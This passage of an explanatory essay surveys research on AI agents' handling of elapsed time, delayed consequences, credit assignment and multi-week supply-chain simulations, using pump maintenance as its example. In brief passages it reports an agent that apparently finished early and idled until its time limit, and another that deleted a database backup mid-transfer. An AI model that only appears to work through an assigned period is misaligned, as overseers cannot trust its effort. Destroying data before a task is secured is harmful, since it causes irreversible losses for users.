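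The language used to describe the problem to the scheduler also affects accuracy. CP-SAT can express that step 2 must finish before step 4 starts in a single constraint, while PDDL2.1, a standard planning language, requires conditions, effects and goals that all have to match. Models writing PDDL2.1 directly got almost no plans right. When they wrote a simple list instead and an ordinary program translated it into PDDL2.1, accuracy rose to 79%, so the models had understood most of the problems.

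A scheduler can't supply information that the model leaves out. If the model omits the rule that a pump must be empty before anyone opens it, the schedule may be optimal under that model but dangerous to carry out.

Plans also have to change while people are carrying them out. Suppose 40 minutes into the repair, the depot reports that fetching the kit will take 70 minutes in total. The pump is already empty, so the new finishing time is 70 + 40 = 110 minutes. A system that rewrites the whole plan might schedule the draining again. On a set of kitchen tasks, CP-SAT with language models got 98.8% of plans right when nothing changed, but only 46.1% when events interrupted them. Accuracy recovered to 84.5% when the researchers kept finished and running steps as they were and had the model update only what the event had changed. An agent therefore needs a reliable record of what has already happened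 as well as a scheduler.

### Noticing that time has passed

An agent must also judge whether its information is still current. The pressure in a water main can change within seconds, while the pump's model number never changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement with conversations in which a user asks a question after a delay. The agent could reuse what it had looked up earlier or look it up again, and people had voted on which was better.

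Random choice scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because they had no record of how long the delay had been. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not the delay made it necessary. Some open models wrote out their reasoning, and fewer than 4% of those texts included a timestamp.

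A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed examples helped strong reasoning models such as o3, and further training on people's choices greatly improved the small models that received it. These models are now more than a year old. The test measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the old information had changed.

Other work changes how the agent learns the time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that telling agents how much time remained changed the outcomes of simulated hiring negotiations, which suggests the agents had not been tracking it themselves. *ChronoState* (2026) gives a model the elapsed time through a hidden channel instead of the visible text, to help it decide whether its earlier information is still usable.

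Recent agents can check a clock at any time, but they differ greatly in how well they use it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate runs without a set period, it compared each agent's forecast of how long it would take with the actual time. In the table, a typical miss of 2 means the agent took, or forecast, twice or half the correct time.

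| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss, requested time | Typical miss, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 2.6 |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When the requested time was 16 times longer, it worked only 1.9 times longer, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. On one question with a 75-second limit, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. Astra kept time better but did not always work throughout. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up.

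The agents could estimate afterwards how long they had taken if their records contained timestamps. Sol's typical error was 1.07 with timestamps and 5.38 without. A clock and a timestamped record are therefore enough to measure elapsed time, but they don't ensure that the agent checks the time, forecasts well or keeps watching a pump for the full hour. An outside timer can prompt the agent to take a new reading, or stop the agent when the hour is over.

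### Acting while the world moves on

When a water main bursts, the situation keeps changing while an AI agent reasons about what to do. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on three games that keep running while the agent reasons. It also proposes AgileThinker, in which one process plans while another uses the unfinished plan to act quickly. AgileThinker did better than either process alone as the games became harder and faster.

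A year later, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to choose when to stop reasoning and act. They measured speed as the number of tokens the model could write before the game moved. The table shows the results for Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road. In this test the frog had to make a round trip, which was not part of the training.

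| Training | Wins at 400 tokens per move | Wins at 50 tokens per move | Main failure at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 49% | 0% | hit before acting |
| With a fixed cap on reasoning | 97% | 24% | wrong move |
| In a moving game, with all three changes | 95% | 69% | hit before acting |

The model trained in a game that waits for the player made no wrong moves, but at the higher speed it never acted in time. The capped model always acted in time but reasoned too little. Good results in a test that waits for the agent are therefore poor evidence of how it would handle an emergency such as a burst main.

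The successful method trained the model in a moving game, gave it new observations while it was still reasoning, and gradually increased the speed from a slow start. In the game Snake, new observations helped most when the model had 200 tokens per move, raising its score from 0.56 to 0.94. At 50 tokens they added little, probably because the model had no time to use them, but gradually increasing the speed raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85.

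In these tests, AgileThinker did much worse than the model with all three changes, even under mild time pressure. Schneider and colleagues had built it on the model trained in a game that waits, and its extra process for quick actions did not make up for the lack of real-time training. The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and two simple games. The training also requires control over how fast the environment runs, so a utility would need a simulator of its pipes.

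A clock can show the agent that its pressure reading is 90 seconds old, and a scheduler can plan the repair, but neither slows the leak. An automatic valve can close when the pressure drops below a set limit, without waiting for the agent to finish reasoning. The agent then has time to work out how to restore the supply.

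## How delayed effects enter a decision through training and planning

A system may contain the information that skipped maintenance causes breakdowns months later and still cancel the maintenance, because having that information doesn't ensure that it affects the decision. A delayed effect can influence a decision either through training, if similar choices were rewarded according to how they turned out, or through planning, if the system simulates the future before it acts.

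### How discounting shrinks a late effect

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the return. This is the sum of all future rewards r, weighted by the discount factor γ:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

A discount factor γ multiplies the weight of an effect k steps away by γ^k. At 500 steps, the effect retains 0.7% of its weight if γ is 0.99 and 61% if γ is 0.999.

In the pump example, cancelling one service saves $400 now and causes 0.175 extra breakdowns on average, which cost $700 later. If each step is one day, this is how much of the $700 still counts when the agent decides:

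| Delay of the breakdown | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $518 | $679 |
| 120 days | $210 | $621 |
| 365 days | $18 | $486 |

With γ = 0.99, cancelling the services looks profitable whenever the breakdowns are at least 56 days away. They are at least three months away, so an agent that maximises this return perfectly will cancel. More training or a better causal map won't change its choice, because the goal itself gives the breakdowns too little weight.

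A discount factor means little without the length of a step. With monthly steps, γ = 0.99 gives an outcome four months away 96% of its original weight. A yearly interest rate of 5%, which a finance department might use, corresponds to a daily γ of about 0.99987. The utility should ask a vendor for both the discount factor and the step length.

Language-model agents often receive a single undiscounted reward at the end of a task. This gives full weight to effects that occur before the reward and none to those that occur after it. For example, if an agent is rewarded when scheduling software accepts its maintenance plan, breakdowns that happen later don't affect the reward.

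### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

Even a late reward with its full weight is hard to learn from, because other events affect it too. Suppose a program tries each of two actions n times, and the return varies between trials with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference d at two standard errors, the program needs

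n = 8σ² / d²

trials of each action. If d is 1, that means 8 trials when σ is 1, but 800 when σ is 10.

By the same calculation, the amount of data needed depends on what the reward measures. If the utility compares individual pumps, it needs about 49 serviced and 49 unserviced ones to detect the $700 difference in breakdown costs. If the only reward is the whole utility's yearly breakdown cost, the other 199 pumps add a standard deviation of about $21,000, and a program would need about 7,500 simulated years per option to detect the effect of one service. Longer delays usually make the effect even harder to detect, because more unrelated events happen before the result arrives.

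Delay makes an action's value harder to learn with either standard method. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed the action, including all the unrelated noise. Temporal-difference methods correct each step's estimate using the next step's estimate, so information about a late reward travels back only gradually. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of temporal-difference updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the delay.

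### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

Their solution is reward redistribution, which rewards each step for how much it changes the expected outcome:

1. Collect complete episodes, each with its observations, actions and final return.
2. Train a network to predict the final return after every step. RUDDER uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it.
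3. Give each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. At the end, add the difference between the actual return and the last prediction, so that the total stays the same.
5. Train the agent on the new rewards.

Suppose an agent has serviced a random half of the pumps each year. A pump costs an average of $1,100 a year with a service and $1,400 without, so the predicted return before the agent decides is −$1,250. The table shows one pump that the agent leaves unserviced.

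| Event | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | −$1,250 | −$1,250 |
| January: no service | −$1,400 | −$150 |
| April: vibration rises | −$2,400 | −$1,000 |
| July: breakdown | −$4,000 | −$1,600 |

The new rewards add up to −$4,000, the pump's actual cost. Skipping the service gives the agent a reward of −$150 in January, while servicing the pump would have given it $150. The January reward would be the same if the pump had survived the year, because luck affects only the later rows. With an accurate predictor, the agent can therefore learn from the immediate reward alone.

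The best policy stays the same even if the predictor is poor, because the total reward for each episode doesn't change. The predictor still has to handle the noise, but it can learn to recognise costs that have nothing to do with the decision. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Bad weather delays deliveries and adds costs for every brand. Once a network can recognise these costs, the repairer can set them aside and judge the brand from fewer sales.

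The predictor also can't learn about a late effect until that effect has occurred in enough episodes. In a small repair-and-transport task in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), the network starts learning only after more than 256 complete episodes. The utility's 200 pumps produce 200 complete episodes a year.

A predictor can also credit the wrong step. If vibration is enough to predict a breakdown, the network may not use the missed service that led to the vibration. RUDDER counters this by giving the network the changes between steps, because a full description of the current state could already include the effects of all earlier steps.

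In one experiment, only the first two moves of a 20-move episode mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right moves far faster than the older methods, though Arjona-Medina and colleagues had designed the task to expose a weakness in those methods. The results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER finished with a higher average score than the baseline in 29 and a lower one in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling. The researchers warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences.

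### Remembering an event and crediting an action

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another method, Temporal Value Transport, which credits past steps that the agent retrieves from an external memory. Retrieval indicates that a step is correlated with the current return, but the step may not have caused it.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that memory and credit assignment are separate abilities. They define memory length as how far back an observation can be and still matter now. Credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives. Suppose a $400 service in January prevents $700 of breakdown costs, spread evenly from April to December. The savings first exceed the price in September, so the credit assignment length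 is nine months. An agent that compares totals only up to August will conclude that skipping the service is better.

Ni and colleagues used two versions of a maze to separate remembering early information from linking an early action to a later reward. In the first, a sign at the start shows which of two exits at the far end is correct. The agent must remember the sign, but it learns at once whether each step along the corridor was right. In the second, the sign is one step behind the start, so the agent should begin by stepping back to read it, a move that earns nothing until the last step of the episode.

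Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, solved the first version even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, but they failed the second at 250 steps. Adding layers helped at lengths of around 100 steps but not at longer ones. These were small networks that started with no knowledge, whereas a current language model may have read thousands of times that it helps to look at a sign first. The distinction still matters when a vendor advertises a long memory, because an agent that can recall every service since January may never have learned that the January service was worth its price.

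*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information persists between sessions. None of these measures how long an action's effects take to appear, and neither does METR's task length.

### One reward for a hundred turns

Language-model agents face the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a solution to a hard competition math problem can run to 30,000 tokens, while an agent's attempt at a task typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. At the end, the training procedure may receive only a signal of whether the attempt succeeded.

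A common method called GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each result with the group's average:

credit = (result − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every step of a successful attempt gets a credit of +1.73, and every step of a failed one gets −0.58. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3 and then acts correctly for 60 turns, all of its turns receive the same penalty. These errors average out over many attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that researchers have responded by creating signals for individual steps.

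Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, derive such a signal from the attempts that GRPO already collects. They merge identical situations from all the attempts into one graph and estimate the chance of success from each situation. A step's credit is

log(chance of success after the step / chance of success before it)

A step that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% receives a credit of log 2 = +0.69, and one that lowers it from 40% to 10% receives −1.39. The ratio of the new chance to the old one also measures how much more common the action is among successful attempts than among all attempts from that situation. This is similar to reward redistribution, since each step receives credit for changing the expected outcome. The training procedure then standardises this credit among actions taken in the same situation and adds it to the GRPO credit.

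The table shows success rates after training with GRPO, with GraphHCA, and with GraphGPO, an earlier method that credits steps for shortening the path to the goal. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, WebShop has online shopping tasks, and Sokoban has box-pushing puzzles.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GraphGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 71.1% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
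| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 64.1% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 71.1% | 81.6% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any good signal for individual steps, and the choice of formula adds at most a few points. The gains over GRPO were especially large on the household tasks that take the most steps. On one that requires moving two objects, the smaller model's success rate rose from 51.6% to 95.8%. Averaging over what usually followed a situation also mattered, because an action that could work out well is less valuable if the agent usually fails to follow through. When Zhu and colleagues used the best observed continuation instead, overall success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

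Other recent methods differ in how far they trust the signal for a single step. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the signal's weight when later randomness explains most of the variation in results, which is the case where σ is large. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the weight according to how improbable the model's response was. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the turns it considers critical when it summarises its work, and the training procedure compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts. All three outperformed the alternatives in their own tests. *VICT* (2026) gives an action extra credit only if observable evidence links it to part of the final check.

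These methods rely on conditions that don't hold in real maintenance. GraphHCA's derivation assumes that an action in a given situation always has the same result. The method also needs attempts that pass through identical situations, and the trainer must be able to start the same task eight times. The utility could do this in a simulator, but it can't rerun the real events of last January. The household tasks also end after at most dozens of steps, so success on them is no evidence that the methods work when effects take months.

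### When a log cannot settle the credit

Assigning credit to an action requires knowing what it caused, and a log may not contain enough information to determine that. Zhang proves that if the log omits a confounder, even the sign of an action's credit can remain undetermined.

To apply the proof to pumps, suppose half the pumps sound rough, the crews service exactly those, and every pump survives the year. The log records the services but not the sound. In one possible world, the rough pumps would have failed without service and servicing the quiet ones would have done no harm, so servicing a random pump raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points. In another, the rough pumps would have survived anyway and service would have ruined the quiet ones, so servicing a random pump lowers its chance of survival by 50 points. Both worlds produce the same log, so no training method can distinguish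 them from that log alone.

Zhang also shows that if a trainer can restore the exact situation before an action, try both options and continue under the same conditions, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Giving a language model the same text again doesn't restore the files, web pages or pumps that the agent was acting on. For real pumps, the closest substitute is a trial that assigns maintenance at random.

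### The argument that reasoning is greedy

Training helps most with decisions that resemble earlier ones. For an unfamiliar decision, the system has to work out the late effects when it makes the choice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models doesn't do this and amounts to a greedy policy, which scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one. The score reflects how good the next step looks and need not include later effects.

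They prove three propositions about such policies. The first is that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. If it scores action A above action B, there is a possible environment where A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of any size one step later. The greedy policy chooses A and gets zero.

Second, considering more options doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores and drops the rest. If B is 8 and the environment has nine attractive but worthless first moves, the search drops the one good plan before its reward becomes visible.

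Third, even a little lookahead can solve the problem. If the policy simulates one step beyond each action, the simulation includes the reward that follows action B, and the policy chooses the correct action.

A further result in the paper's appendix matters more for slow effects. Lookahead of k steps fails in the same way when the rewards lie just beyond k. If an episode has H steps and the largest reward for a single step is R, the loss in the worst case is at least

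R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Over 13 monthly steps, an agent that looks three months ahead can lose at least 3R. With a 12-month lookahead, this formula no longer guarantees any loss.

### Traps and the FLARE method

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. Each network contained at least one path to the answer. The researchers identified traps among the first moves, meaning moves that had one of the highest immediate scores but put the answer out of reach or much further away, even though a better move was available.

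They also built a planner called FLARE, which makes each decision in five steps:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The planner runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep, and divides them between promising actions and ones it has rarely tried.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each path as a whole.
4. Each action receives the average score of the paths that pass through it.
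5. The agent takes only the best first action and then plans again from the new situation.

| Method | Fell into the trap | First error at step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

All the strategies the researchers compared did equally well when the correct first move was forced, and all failed when the trap was forced instead. Across four language models and two agent frameworks, FLARE answered questions correctly 11 to 12 percentage points more often than greedy choice did.

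The trap rates partly depend on how the researchers defined a trap. They counted a move as a trap only if it ranked high on the score that the greedy policy maximises, so the policy was bound to choose many traps. The rates therefore don't show how common traps are in real decisions.

FLARE would also need changes before it could help with the pumps. With monthly steps, its simulations would stop after three months, just before the first breakdowns. It would favour servicing only if the model that scores the paths detected the worn seals and accounted for their later effects. FLARE also needs a world model, which the links supply exactly in the network of facts. The utility would need a simulator based on its causal map, and errors in that simulator would lead to bad plans.

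### Whether current reasoning models are greedy

The propositions are correct, but they apply only to policies whose scores ignore the future. If an agent's scores include later costs, and it scores servicing at −$1,100 and skipping at −$1,400, then picking the higher score is the right choice even though the rule is greedy. Reward redistribution aims to produce scores that include delayed effects. A reasoning model can also look ahead by writing out the likely consequences of several options before it picks one. Finding out whether a given model is greedy in the harmful sense, choosing by scores that ignore the future, therefore requires measurement.

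Wang and colleagues ran their diagnostic experiments mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that isn't trained to reason at length. One of their comparisons weakens the general claim. On ALFWorld, an agent that chose step by step succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any external planner. With 200 tasks in the test, the last two results differ by less than one task.

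Stronger models have since done well on problems that require long plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of the kind used in planning competitions and checked every plan with a program. In the 2026 version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks.

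In some of these tasks, a short-sighted choice can make the goal unreachable. In one type, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and must pick up enough spanners along the way to tighten the nuts at the end. Picking up a spanner brings no benefit until much later. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these tasks, but they could have done so by simply picking up every spanner. Sokoban is a stricter test because one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good, and no simple rule prevents it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner.

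These results show that not all language models choose greedily, but they don't show that the models plan well for a utility. Each task states every rule, and the result of each action is certain. Any plan that reaches the goal counts as a success, so a wasteful plan that serviced every pump each week would pass.

Smaller models seem to lack an ability that matters for anticipating late effects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two separate abilities. One is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging whether a goal is still reachable and what every route to it must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected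 the second. A model would need the second to warn a utility before its repair backlog grows too large for the crews ever to catch up. The study didn't include the largest models, which may or may not have the same weakness.

Agents can also fail at long tasks for reasons other than greedy choices. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude models at tasks that they lengthened by adding steps or combining goals. As tasks grew longer, errors in planning and memory came to dominate the failures. In one attempt, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer was complete. The agent may have failed to look ahead, or it may have forgotten the state of the transfer. More lookahead would help with the first problem, and a better record of finished steps would help with the second.

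### Testing weight and foresight separately

The utility can test whether a system gives late effects too little weight or fails to foresee them. To check for the first problem, the tester states every effect, for example that skipping a service saves $400 today and will cost $700 after a given number of months. The tester asks for a decision in separate conversations, changing only the number of months.

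Suppose the system keeps the service when the cost comes after six months, but skips it when the cost comes after nine. It switches at a delay of k months, where γ^k × $700 = $400, so its implied discount factor is between 0.91 and 0.94 per month. An effect one year away then has about a third to a half of its full weight. The utility can compare this discount factor with the interest rate its finance department uses.

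In the second test, the tester leaves out the $700 and gives only the facts needed to calculate it: how much a service slows the wear on the seals, when worn seals fail and what a breakdown costs. If the system chose correctly in the first test but now skips the service, it has failed to work out the late effect, and a simulator or a longer lookahead may help. If it skips the service even when the tester states the cost, it already has the information but gives it too little weight, so looking further ahead won't help.

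## Running agents for simulated weeks and months

An agent could pass all the tests described so far and still manage badly over a year, because the tester chooses the starting situation for each question. In a closed-loop test, the agent's next situation depends on its last decision. Suppose the depot needs 8 seal kits a week and an agent orders 9. If a tester asks for 26 separate orders and accepts anything within 15% of the right answer, the agent passes every time. But those answers don't show whether the agent would leave the depot with 26 surplus kits after a 26-week run or notice the growing stock and order less, in which case the error would hardly matter.

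A bad run can have several causes, which need different remedies. The agent may have made a causal error, misjudging what its actions do or how long they take. It may have lost context by forgetting or misreading what had already happened. Or its policy, the way it turns information into actions, may be poor or unstable. An agent with an unstable policy acts differently each time it meets the same situation.

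### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives an order from the stage below, ships what it can and decides how much to order from the stage above. The factory orders from its own brewery. In a recent version for AI agents, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs 1.00. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on, but only the retailer sees this demand directly.

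People usually play this game badly. In a study from 1989, Sterman fitted players' orders with a simple rule:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

A player with b = 1 fully counts goods on order, and one with b = 0 ignores them, the error that made the depot's stock swing endlessly. The players' average b was about one third. Many of them blamed the swings on customers, although demand had changed only once.

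Researchers recently gave all four roles to language models and compared them with teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 (33% less), and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, averaged 728 (77% less), though the detailed results list the 728 figure under a different small Qwen model. Older models did much worse than the students. GPT-4o mini's costs were more than twice the student average, and Llama 3.3 70B's were more than three times the average.

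GPT-5 mini had a lower average cost than the student teams, but seven of the 11 teams had lower costs than the model's average. A few very expensive games raised the students' average, even after the researchers excluded one team with a cost of 208,920. GPT-5 mini's advantage therefore seems to come from avoiding such games, since a typical student team did slightly better. The Qwen result is stronger because only one team beat Qwen.

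The researchers then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model. Demand, instructions and starting stock were the same every time.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

A company that tried GPT-5 mini once could have seen a cost far below the average or more than twice the average, and it could not have known whether that cost was typical.

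### Why small differences grow

The ordinary bullwhip effect appears within a single game: orders vary more from week to week at each stage further from the customer. The researchers use the term "agent bullwhip" for a similar growth in the differences between repeated runs. Let V(k, t) be the variance, across runs, of the order that stage k places in week t. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one stage to the next or from one week to the next:

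V(k, t) > V(k − 1, t) or V(k, t + 1) > V(k, t)

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variance is 1 for the retailer and 16 for the wholesaler, but someone who looked only at the averages would see no problem, because both are 8 cases.

Qwen-3 4B showed both kinds of growth. Its retailers ordered nearly the same amounts in every run, while its distributors' and factories' orders varied widely between runs, and the differences grew as the game went on. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it.

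A simplified model explains the growth. If an agent orders one case too many by chance, it has one case more than it wanted the next week and orders one fewer. A random error with variance s² therefore adds 2s² to the variance of its orders. The next stage up treats both changes as news about demand and adjusts its forecast. This multiplies the variance by at least

G = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

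Here λ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast, and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target stock covers. With λ = 0.1 and θ = 4, G is about 1.97. If all four stages make random errors of the same size, the factory's orders have at least 1 + G + G² + G³ = 14.5 times the variance of the retailer's. The model allows negative orders, which the real game doesn't, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

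A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed widely. They concluded that the policy itself is at fault. The models overreact to backlogs and don't account for goods already on order, and asking again mostly repeats the same poor reasoning. Based on the formula, voting may also fail because it reduces the random error in each decision, but the remaining error still grows from stage to stage.

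### Budget limits and further training

Two other remedies worked much better. One was a guardrail that capped the agents' total spending at twice the total customer demand. The other was further training with GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. Here are the results for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game:

| Version | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Most expensive run |
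|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With the budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| With further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

A company can use the budget limit with a commercial system because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. In the 20-week game, the limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%. But the researchers knew the total demand when they set it. A company has to guess, and if demand rises, a limit based on last year's sales could block orders the company needs.

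During the further training, the model played simulated games with many other demand patterns, and each order earned a reward based on the costs from that week onwards. One model learned all four roles. When the researchers instead trained four separate models, each on the costs of its own role, the results were worse than with no training. The best version of the joint training also rewarded each role for its own costs, so its better results seem to come from sharing experience across the roles. Supply chains in which every company trains its own agent could therefore have the same problem as the separate models.

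More information didn't always help. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of the fluctuations helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone.

Lost context can explain little of this, because each agent received figures for its stock, backlog and latest delivery every week. Most of the failure came from an unstable policy and from neglecting goods already on order, which Sterman also found in people. All these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 might play more steadily.

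### Reading a situation correctly and still acting badly

The final cost of a run doesn't show whether the agent misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures these two failures separately. The agent orders goods for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Each missed sale costs $20.

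The agent cannot directly observe six changing conditions: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of a canal. It sees only symptoms, some of them misleading. The grade on the supplier's scorecard is always one too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. The agent must write down its reasons for each weekly order, and a second language model then checks whether the agent named the conditions that were really causing trouble.

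Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's cost with two others. The first comes from a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and orders enough each week to bring stock plus goods on order up to about 93 units. The second comes from a reference program that sees the same symptoms as the agent. It uses them to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The agent's skill is

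skill = (cost of the rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the rule − cost of the program)

In one case the simple rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, the model saved $562 and the program saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. An agent that does worse than the rule gets a negative score. Each model ran once on each of 50 series of events.

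| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average delay in noticing | Average skill | Cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected problems about equally well, and the two worst performers detected them fastest. Their responses varied widely. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified growing congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though the same congestion was holding them up. It went four weeks in a row without stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 per week. The reference program kept placing modest orders, which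 arrived after the port had cleared.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight price for four weeks and paid for air freight. It also ordered 80 units when it was selling only about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit. The extra costs continued long after the canal reopened. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the cases with a spike in freight prices, it never used its free option to fix the price, even though the spike appeared in its stated reasons.

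Deb and Krishnan conclude that current agents usually identify what is wrong and fail mainly in acting on it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model only has to name a problem to count as noticing it. A manager also needs to know how long the problem will last, and the reference program received the true probabilities for this while the models received only a general description. Claude Sonnet 5 named the congestion but seems to have misjudged when the trapped goods would arrive, which is a causal error about a delay. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a model that reported every possible problem every week would get a perfect score for noticing. Still, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a rule that ignored the symptoms, so their reactions to what they noticed must often have been too expensive. The models ran in July 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet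 5.5.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also shows this gap, in a simulated supermarket. The agent manages 96 products, each with five possible suppliers. Product data come from the records of a real grocery chain. The agent starts with 30,000, pays 600 a day in rent and has to keep the store going for 180 days.

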